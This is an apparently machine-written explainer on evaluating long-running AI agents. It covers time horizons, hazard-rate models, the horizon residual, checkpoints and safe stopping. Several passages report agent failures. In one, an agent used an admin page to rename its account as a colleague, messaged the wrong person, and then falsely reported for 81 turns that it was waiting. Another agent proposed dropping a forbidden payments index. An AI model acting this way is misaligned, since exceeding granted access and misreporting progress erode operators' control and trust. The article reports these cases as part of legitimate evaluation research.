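# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks: visibility, state lineage, checkpoints, safe stopping, and why a longer run is not by itself evidence of capability

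## What counts as a long task, a long run and a finished run

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It runs a command, reads the result, chooses the next command and continues until the attempt ends. Developers now leave agents running for hours or days, and people often cite the length of a run as a sign of what the agent can do. Evaluating agents on long tasks means checking whether these runs produce correct, finished work and finding out why some fail.

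Suppose a company asks an agent to migrate its customer database. The agent must complete five stages: rewrite the schema (the definition of the tables and their columns), move the stored data into the new tables, update the API that client programs use to reach the data, adapt those programs, and pass a final test of the whole system. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this chain, without the final test, to show what it means for one stage to build on another.

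### Agent, harness, task and episode

The model cannot migrate anything without a harness, the software that runs the control loop, executes the model's commands, stores its notes, retries failed calls and enforces limits. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" to mean the model and the strategy that turns its output into actions, and treats the harness as separate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes a wider view, in which evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The wider definition is more useful for long runs. If the harness restarts the model after every crash, the migration may go on all night when the model's run would have ended in ten minutes without that help, and nobody could separate the two contributions by inspecting the final database.

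A task is a desired end state with a criterion someone can check, such as "every customer record is in the new tables and all tests pass". An episode, or run, is one attempt at the task, from a defined start to success, failure, a stop or a time-out. It differs from a session, which Chen and colleagues define as a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. If an engineer closes her laptop at six and resumes work with the agent at nine, she has had two sessions, but the agent's data migration may still be in its first episode.

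### What "long" can measure

One measure of a task's length is its intrinsic horizon, H\*, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. In the paper's example, buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars on a website takes eight actions, from searching, filtering by price and sorting by rating through to checkout. H\* stays at eight however many attempts an agent needs, which separates the task's length from the agent's inefficiency. An agent that executes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one sub-task is, by this definition, failing repeatedly at a short task.

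Peng and colleagues point out a practical weakness of H\*, which is that someone has to supply the optimum through an expert demonstration, a solver or a formal specification. For a company's own database, there may be no optimum to supply until somebody has finished the migration. They propose two counts that an evaluator can declare in advance. Work exposure is the number of required stages that someone can verify separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages on the deepest chain in which each stage needs the one before it. The migration scores five on both. A hundred independent renames score a hundred on work exposure but one on depth, because a mistake in one rename spoils only that name, whereas a wrong column type in the new schema affects the storage, the API and the clients. Both counts depend on how the evaluator divides the task into stages, so merging the API and client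 stages would leave the migration with four.

Task length can also be measured in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept up to date by the AI evaluation organisation METR, rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a stated success rate, for example 50%. METR says explicitly that this is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. A note by one of the original work's main authors, published by METR (2026) in January, describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a migration that would take an engineer two days might take a capable agent an afternoon. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems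 as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up and work in parallel. Two tasks that each take a person two days can still differ in how many stages they have and how deeply the stages depend on one another.

Clock time, tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text) and history (the amount of earlier text the model can see when it chooses its next action) all measure the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds other units, including tool calls, changes to outside systems and the number of agents taking part. A run can be long in one unit and short in another. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. A report that an agent "ran for a long time" is therefore meaningless without a unit. Even with one, it gives only the size of the attempt,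 which may be very different from the size of the task.

### Where run length and work done come apart

A single shell command can change hundreds of files. In the migration, one script might update every client program in seconds, and the log would contain one action for it. If the agent's database password had expired, the agent might instead repeat the same refused command all night. That run would last far longer without moving any data.

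Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a similar recorded run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent opened the chat system's administration page and renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, and their only effects outside the agent were the renamed account and the misdirected message. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises. Repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations, so observed length often reflects error.

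A long run is not necessarily a bad one, although coding agents' failed runs are longer on average than their successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two collections of real software issues and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer on average. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found a gap in the same direction for each of 19 agents, from 14.0% to 111.9%. But hard tasks produce long runs whatever the result, and agents fail more often on hard tasks. When agents were compared on the same task, across 416 tasks that some solved and others did not, the relation reversed, and the successful agents took about 10% more steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports the same reversal, crediting Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, and adds that gathering context and validating the work separated success from failure. Extra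 steps in the migration log could come from repeated refusals or from an agent testing each table before it moves on, and only the content of the steps would show which.

### Long tasks, long context windows and long-term memory

A long task does not require a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Chen and colleagues use "long-horizon" to describe a task, "long-context" to describe a model, and "long-term memory" to describe a system that keeps information from one step or session available at a later one. Each can occur without the others. A harness can get the migration done with a small context window by replacing old history with summaries, though this may introduce errors. A model whose window fits the whole code base may still start each day with no record of the previous day's schema change. An assistant that stores a user's preferred date format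 has a simple form of long-term memory, even though it may never have handled anything longer than a single query.

An agent can fail to use information that is still in its context window. In a database example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, the user had ruled out any change to the payments schema. During a later clean-up step, the agent proposed dropping an index on the payments tables, even though the prohibition was still in the visible history.

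### When a run is finished

The migration run ends when the process exits, but whether the agent has finished the migration depends on the state of the database. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the transcript, which is the full record of the run, may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the booking system's database. The final message can even come from something other than the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 26 of them, a provider's content filter had shut down the orchestrating agent, after which the harness issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

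They also define finishing formally. A task specification has a goal condition G, a set of invariants I (conditions that must keep holding), a set of authorised actions A and a resource budget B. Task completion means that G holds in the final state. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belonged to A and that the invariants held wherever they applied. In safe termination, the agent instead abstains or passes the problem to a person in a way the specification permits.

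These distinctions matter in the migration. One planning error that Wang, Bai and colleagues list is dropping the backup before the data transfer is complete, which leaves nothing to restore from if the transfer fails. If the transfer succeeds, the final test passes, and a scorer that checks only G would record a success even though the agent broke the rule that the backup must survive until the end.

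### Terms for inspecting a run

State is everything the next step depends on: files, running processes, the model's context, and outside systems such as the customer database.

Visibility is how much of a run an evaluator or user can inspect, including actions, tool outputs, changes, human help and stops. In the migration, it lets them see what the agent did overnight and whether an engineer stepped in. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed activity logs that record certain inputs and outputs, partly so that investigators could trace an incident. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, covering the inputs, execution and outputs of the agent under evaluation.

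State lineage is the record of which earlier state each state came from and what changed it. If an early table wrongly includes deleted customers, lineage shows which later tables inherited the mistake. An ordinary log may not be enough for this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that work on provenance mostly produces static logs, and seldom the record of derivations needed to undo a change.

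A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can continue. For example, a checkpoint saved after the schema and storage stages lets the agent resume at the API stage after a crash without repeating them. In their paper on *Planarian*, a system for managing agent state, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the saved parts must be consistent with each other, because files from one moment and a database from another may describe an environment that never existed.

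A milestone is an intermediate condition that a benchmark checks and scores, such as every record having arrived in the new tables. The score shows how far the agent got, but it can't be used to restart the migration.

Recovery means noticing an error, repairing its effects and returning to useful work. For example, an agent that copied some customers twice recovers if it finds the duplicates and removes them before it touches the API. Shen (2026) notes in *Evaluating Long-Running Agentic Workflows* that an agent that resumes after an interruption without a durable record of its earlier actions may repeat one that has already taken effect, such as charging a payment.

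In a safe stop, the run ends or pauses, and the agent makes no further changes, leaves no operation half-finished, provides a report, and does not restart without permission. For example, an engineer should be able to halt the migration in the middle of the storage stage and still have a usable database.

The sources differ most on the term "safe stop". *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a narrow test, which is that the agent issues no further commands after the halt and reports the reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes much further, calling for human operators to be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a stop has to settle outside the model, including running tools, open approval requests and helper agents. The EU AI Act requires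 that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that such requirements are rarely detailed enough to establish what a safe state is. He contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, which needs a sequenced shutdown. Stopping a database copy halfway through is more like shutting down the plant.

### Whether the system works, and why it fails

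Peng and colleagues distinguish two purposes of evaluation that are often confused in long-task results. A deployment benchmark tests whether the complete system succeeds under realistic budgets and rules. For the migration, the evaluator hands over the whole job and checks the database at the end. A diagnostic benchmark uses controlled comparisons to explain the result. The evaluator might start the agent at the API stage twice, once from a storage layer that experts prepared correctly and once from the storage layer the agent itself left behind. If the agent passes only from the prepared state, the inherited state is a possible cause of the failure, provided that the visible history, the information supplied and the budget were the same both times.

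A company choosing an agent needs to know how often it will finish the job in deployment, while a developer repairing one needs to know why it fails. An agent that completes short jobs but fails the migration may have had more chances to make an ordinary mistake, faced harder individual steps, or been hindered by accumulated damage from its own earlier work. A low success rate in deployment doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

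The thesis to test is that run length describes an episode, and that a claim about capability also needs evidence of what the task required, whether the outcome passed a check, and how the agent reached it. The thesis would be wrong if run length alone predicted verified success across different tasks and agents. In the coding-agent data, the relation between run length and success changes sign when the comparison holds the task fixed, which counts against such a rule, at least for software repair.

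## What step-by-step success rates predict for a whole task

We can calculate from step-by-step success rates how often an agent should fail the database migration through ordinary mistakes alone. Anyone who thinks long tasks cause some further difficulty has to show that the agent fails more often than that.

### When every stage has to succeed

Suppose a task has n stages, the agent passes each one with probability p, the outcomes are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The probabilities multiply, so the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 90% per stage, the five-stage migration succeeds 59% of the time.

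To find how long a task can get before success drops to some threshold s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n × ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p,

rounded up to a whole stage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state this result under the same assumptions. For a threshold of 50%, the answer is 7 stages at 90% per stage, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When p is close to one, ln p is roughly minus the error rate, so success falls to half at a length of about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles that length. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 98% to 99% per step looks trivial, but it moves the halfway point from 35 steps to 69.

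The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate per stage from the success rate on whole tasks. If an agent finishes half of its 69-stage tasks and never repairs a mistake, it must be passing about 99% of the stages, so success on long tasks can be strong evidence of reliability. But n is the number of stages the task requires, not the number of commands in the log.

Even a simple task can violate the assumption that p is constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then gave them one word per turn and asked for the running total without any intermediate reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant 99% success rate per turn would have kept it above 50% until turn 69.

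People also use pⁿ to explain results they already have. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using language models in chatbots for static analysis, the inspection of program code without running it. With the model Qwen 72B, an agent that chose its own tools produced the right result 25.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for another approach. The agent averaged 4.8 steps, and the paper explains its low score by arguing that even 90% accuracy per step would yield only about 59% overall. But nobody measured the 90%, and 59% is more than twice what the agent achieved. A 25% success rate over 4.8 steps would require about 75% accuracy per step. If p is free to vary, pⁿ can match any result. *Less Is More* presents compounding as a hypothesis that the experiment did not isolate.

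### The half-life model

The number of stages depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses time instead of stages. He assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. He measures time by how long a human would need for the work, not by how long the agent runs.

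To get the formula, divide a task of length t into tiny pieces of length d, each with a failure probability of λd. The agent survives all t/d pieces with probability (1 − λd)^(t/d). As the pieces shrink, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt).

The 50% horizon is the length at which S(t) = 0.5, which is −ln 0.5 / λ. The 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / λ. Dividing the second by the first removes λ and leaves ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 for any agent. As a rough check, three stretches at 80% each give 0.8³ = 51%, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation puts the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth.

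Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. Dividing the work differently doesn't change the total risk, so an agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in sequence.

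Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results on 170 tasks. Overall they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, though better for some agents and worse for others, and they used one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. He took this as suggestive evidence that long tasks are series of steps in which any one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but he did not run a formal statistical comparison. The exponential curve fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, yet their success rate there was still above 20%. Perhaps people correct their mistakes better, or perhaps the graph mixed people of different ability. The agents' results also differed from the exponential model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original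 paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the model predicts about three times shorter.

### One curve, several explanations

METR's curve, which METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, is equivalent to

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls with length. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives a curve of this form from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part. In his model, a task draws a set of random numbers to represent the difficulty of its parts, and the agent draws a set to represent its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. If the size of the task's set is proportional to human time, β comes out at 1, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50%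 horizon. Hilton checked METR's fitted curves and found values from 0.71 to 1.13 for the AI models. So the hardest part alone could produce roughly the decline that Ord attributed to an accumulation of equal risks. Ord replied that he regarded his own model as a null hypothesis and expected something to beat it eventually.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard is probably not constant but declines. He changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^κ), where c sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. METR's measured ratio of four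 to six is consistent with these estimates, since it corresponds to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82.

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well in the middle, and they differ greatly at the high success rates that much practical work needs. Here is what the formulas imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds |
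| METR's form with β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |

Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and on these figures it is hard to disagree.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. The curve therefore can't support Hamilton's reading of it as a sign that agents do not accumulate errors and get worse. Suppose that an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks are hard. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 60% of the time on average. On two-hour tasks it succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, an average of 45%. A constant hazard for the whole collection would predict 36%, so the hazard seems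 to fall. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proves that such mixtures can produce every curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less, meaning every curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Those curves are also compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty, since both require two hours without failure. This still holds when easy and hard tasks are mixed, and in the example both probabilities are 45%. If the hazard rises during a task, both short runs will succeed more often than the single long one does, and if it falls, less often.

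When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model's 95% interval clearly indicated a declining hazard. Comparisons between runs from different batches indicated a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the older of two data releases. Results from the newer release were less clear, and none of its ten frontier models showed a rise on the tasks for which METR had timed people directly. The test assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The second assumption can't be checked with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths. A rising hazard might therefore mean that errors compound, or only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

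So a time-horizon curve does not show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during a run, however well the curve fits the data. Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether any general theory predicts long-horizon reliability.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose measuring the stage success rates separately instead of inferring them from the final result. The evaluator divides the migration into stages in advance, gives each stage a test, and prepares a correct checkpoint from which it can start. The agent then attempts each stage many times from its checkpoint, using the same model, harness and tools that it will use for the whole job. These are restored-state runs. The pass rate qᵢ estimates the agent's chance of passing stage i when all the earlier stages are correctly complete. Multiplying the rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task:

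E = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Next the evaluator has the agent do the whole migration in continuous runs and records the observed success rate, O. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

Γ = ln(E / O).

This differs from the "Residual Gap" in *SWE-Residual* (2026), which is the difference in percentage points between success from clean and inherited starting states.

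Unlike pⁿ, the product of the stages' success rates allows for stages of unequal difficulty. It also doesn't require the stages to be independent, if each rate is the chance of passing that stage given that the earlier ones passed. But an evaluator who measures these rates from prepared states and applies them to full runs is assuming that they still hold when the agent starts each stage from the state it left behind.

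In Peng and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from a prepared checkpoint. The predicted rate of completing all four in a continuous run is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent matched that rate, the 20% failure rate on each repair would be enough to explain its failures. If it completed all four in only 10% of runs, Γ would be ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41, meaning that it succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted.

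If the evaluator can also test the continuous runs at each stage boundary, the evaluator can split the residual by stage. Let rᵢ be the success rate at stage i among the continuous runs that passed all the earlier stages. The residual is then the sum of the terms ln(qᵢ / rᵢ). Peng and colleagues suppose terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. With the largest term, 0.6, a repair that succeeds 80% of the time from a clean start succeeds only about 44% of the time when the agent reaches it on its own. An evaluator would investigate the third repair first, though the damage may have happened earlier. In the migration, a wrong column type could pass the schema test and cause no failure until the API stage.

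Small samples make the residual very imprecise. If the evaluator runs stage i mᵢ times and the full task m₀ times, and all the runs are independent, the variance is approximately

Σ (1 − qᵢ) / (mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − O) / (m₀O).

With 50 runs of each repair and 50 full runs, each repair adds 0.2 / (50 × 0.8) = 0.005 to the variance of the residual, or 0.02 for all four. The full runs add 0.9 / (50 × 0.1) = 0.18. The total variance is 0.20, so the standard error is about 0.45. A 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.53 to 2.29, which means the agent's real shortfall could be anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 10.

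Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the full runs, because a 10% success rate in 50 attempts means just five successes. Another 150 runs of each repair would reduce the standard error only to 0.43, while the same amount of work spent on 150 more full runs would reduce it to about 0.25. The stage-by-stage figures are even less certain, because each later stage includes only the runs that passed the earlier ones.

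Evaluations often reuse the same tasks for the stage runs and the full runs, so the independence assumption fails. Peng and colleagues say that the formula then understates the uncertainty, which is true when errors in the stage estimates are positively correlated with each other. But when errors in the stage estimates are positively correlated with errors in the full-run estimate, they partly cancel in the ratio, and the formula overstates the uncertainty. The paper recommends resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, and measuring how much the residual varies, which avoids the problem.

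### A hundred renames and a four-layer migration

The product of the step success rates reflects a task's work exposure, or number of stages, but not its dependency depth, or the length of its longest chain of dependent stages. The product is 37% both for a hundred independent renames at 99% each and for a four-layer migration (schema, storage, API, clients) at 78% per layer. An agent that fails at the renames has usually got only one or two names wrong, which a person can correct in a minute, but an agent that gets the schema wrong may have built the other three layers on the mistake.

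Depth also affects how far to trust the prediction. For the independent renames, rates measured separately should carry over fairly well to the full job. In the migration, every layer after the first builds on the agent's earlier work, which prepared checkpoints replace. A large residual on the migration and none on the renames would suggest that inherited state matters, but only if the stages were about equally hard for the agent in both tasks. Peng and colleagues therefore propose four groups of tasks that combine shallow and deep chains with easy and hard stages, measuring difficulty by the agent's success rate on each stage.

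Even the renames can fail together if the agent does all one hundred with a single script. If that script is right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 99% of the time rather than 37%. If the agent instead makes the changes one by one in a growing context, an early mistake may affect how it handles later names, even though the renames don't depend on each other.

### Where the product breaks down

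Retries are the most obvious problem. Suppose that an attempt at a stage succeeds 60% of the time, does irreparable damage 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. An agent passes three such stages in a row without retrying 22% of the time. With unlimited retries, it passes each stage 86% of the time (0.6 / 0.7) and all three 63% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models such loops with an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches final success or final failure. The model gives the probability of success within d steps, which cannot fall as d grows because d is the number of steps the agent may take. Someone who confuses d with the n in pⁿ, which is the number of stages the agent must pass, could conclude that giving an agent more time makes it less likely to finish.

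Agents do recover from some errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), which examined 727 runs containing errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. If every error were fatal, both figures would be zero. The gap does not measure the benefit of recovery, because the errors that agents recover from may be milder or occur on easier tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, which left out the runs in which recovery had worked. In the 95 runs they examined, something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, and no response ever removed it.

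A task may also have more than one good solution. In the migration, an agent might sensibly move customer addresses into their own table, while the evaluator's checkpoint for the API stage keeps them in the main customer table. The pass rate from that checkpoint is then measured on a database this agent would never have produced. For such tasks, Peng and colleagues recommend either building later checkpoints to match each solution or simulating the transitions between compatible states.

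Averaging success rates across tasks can create a residual by itself. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the agent survived each hour 60% of the time on average. If each hour is a stage, multiplying the averages predicts 36% success over two stages, while the true figure is 45%. The residual would be −0.22 even though nothing unusual had happened in any run. To avoid this, the evaluator has to multiply the rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

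Starting from a checkpoint can also reveal the plan to the agent. An agent that starts at a stage called "update the API" learns that the API needs updating and that the storage layer is finished. In the continuous run, it would have to work out both. The extra information raises qᵢ, so the residual looks like harm from a long run when it actually comes from the hint. Peng and colleagues suggest testing one version that names the stages and another that states only the goal. Budgets need similar care, because five stages with an hour each may allow more retries in total than one continuous run.

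### What the sign of the residual means

A positive residual means the agent does worse in continuous runs than its stage results predict. It may have damaged the database, lost track of the goal in a long history, or skipped a check, but it may also have had less information or a smaller budget than in the stage runs. A residual near zero means there is no detectable difference between the predicted and observed results, though a loss at one stage can cancel a gain at another. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it used feedback from earlier stages or went back to fix a mistake.

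None of these results proves a cause, because the restored-state and continuous runs usually differ in several ways. If the evaluator suspects that the long history is responsible, the next step is to repeat the comparison with the history periodically cleared and everything else unchanged, and calculate new expected and observed rates. A drop in the residual would be much better evidence of the history's effect than the original residual.

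The residual is also of little use when the predicted success rate is close to zero. Twenty stages at 80% each give an expected success rate of 1.2%, so an agent that performed exactly as predicted would fail all of 50 full runs more than half the time. Errors in the tests can matter as much. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a second judge disagreed with tests taken from the original pull request on 32.4% of graded runs, compared with 1.4% for verifiers written by hand for the purpose. They also accept that two reasonable ways of preparing checkpoints could give residuals of opposite sign. The evaluator should then report the range and draw no firm conclusion.

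Their proposal is a position paper, and the four-repair example is hypothetical. None of the nine earlier studies they compared with the full protocol had carried it out, although each component had been used before. SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of software changes, comes close. Agents scored roughly 80% or more on milestones they attempted separately, but at most 38% in continuous work. However, its published analysis does not multiply the separate rates along the chains of dependent milestones, so nobody knows how much of that gap ordinary compounding would explain.

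## Task length measured in human working time

The horizon residual requires a task divided into stages. METR's time horizon treats each task as one unit and requires only its length in human working time. One scale can therefore cover tasks as different as repairing a script and training a model, but the result does not show what happened during any run.

### How METR times people and scores agents

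The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR times most of them by paying professionals, who have an average of about five years' relevant experience, to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

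METR then connects the model to a harness, which it chooses and adjusts on a small separate set of tasks, and runs every task in the main set six times independently. Each run has token and time limits. The calculation does not include the run's duration, so an agent that solves a task in four minutes gets the same credit as one that solves it in four hours.

The last step is to fit the curve from the previous section, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). It becomes a straight line if success is written as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

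ln(S / (1 − S)) = β × (ln h − ln t).

The fitting program looks for the 50% horizon h and the steepness β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

### A worked fit

Suppose a suite has five tasks at each of four lengths, and an agent attempts every task six times, for 30 runs per length. The agent succeeds in 27 runs on the 15-minute tasks, 20 on the one-hour tasks, 10 on the four-hour tasks and 3 on the 16-hour tasks.

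The best-fitting curve has β = 1.04 and h = 2 hours, so it crosses 50% at two hours even though the suite contains no two-hour task. Its predicted success rates of 90%, 67%, 33% and 10% match the results. The log-odds of 80% is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Here the divisor is about 3.8, which makes the 80% horizon 32 minutes.

METR's actual calculation also gives tasks different weights. To calculate the confidence interval, METR randomly resamples task groups, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time, and records how much the horizon varies.

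An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% success can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Zhao's analysis, this kind of mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the hazard appear to fall.

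### What the number leaves out

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR explains that agents take fewer actions, often write code in one go, and have less to look up. It does not publish run times, because they depend heavily on the company serving the model and on the setup. Nobody can therefore convert a five-hour horizon into a run length, or a developer's announced 30-hour run into a horizon.

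The rule against counting 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task also applies to searching ten million words for a few facts, because that work is just as easy to divide up. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The database migration would qualify. In Peng and colleagues' terms, METR is looking for dependency depth, but it does not count the stages in each task or report the task's depth.

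The human times are also for newcomers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an engineer who already knows the company's database might need much less time.

A 50% horizon of five hours also doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its shorter tasks. In the January note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to sort out.

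### Figures and intervals

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, gave new estimates for 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. These are five of them:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
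| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so these values no longer exactly match its chart. The correction hardly matters for a single model because the intervals are so wide. On the older suite, Opus 4.5 had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20. According to the January note, its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but he still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

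An agent's measured horizon also depends on the task suite. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two suites, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the new model and cautions against taking the number literally.

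### The 80% horizon is not a second measurement

A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, lists METR's values on the older suite. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR reported 25 minutes. o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, but METR reported 20 minutes. Both agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant hazard would suggest.

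That comparison is weaker than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, which is symmetric when time is on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so the curve puts its 20% horizon 5.5 times above the 50% horizon, at roughly 12.5 hours. The agent's real success rate on 12-hour tasks could be quite different. The January note warns that better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon, because the whole curve tilts to fit them. Its author recommends a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks. For 99% horizons, he thinks an evaluator would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored.

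### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

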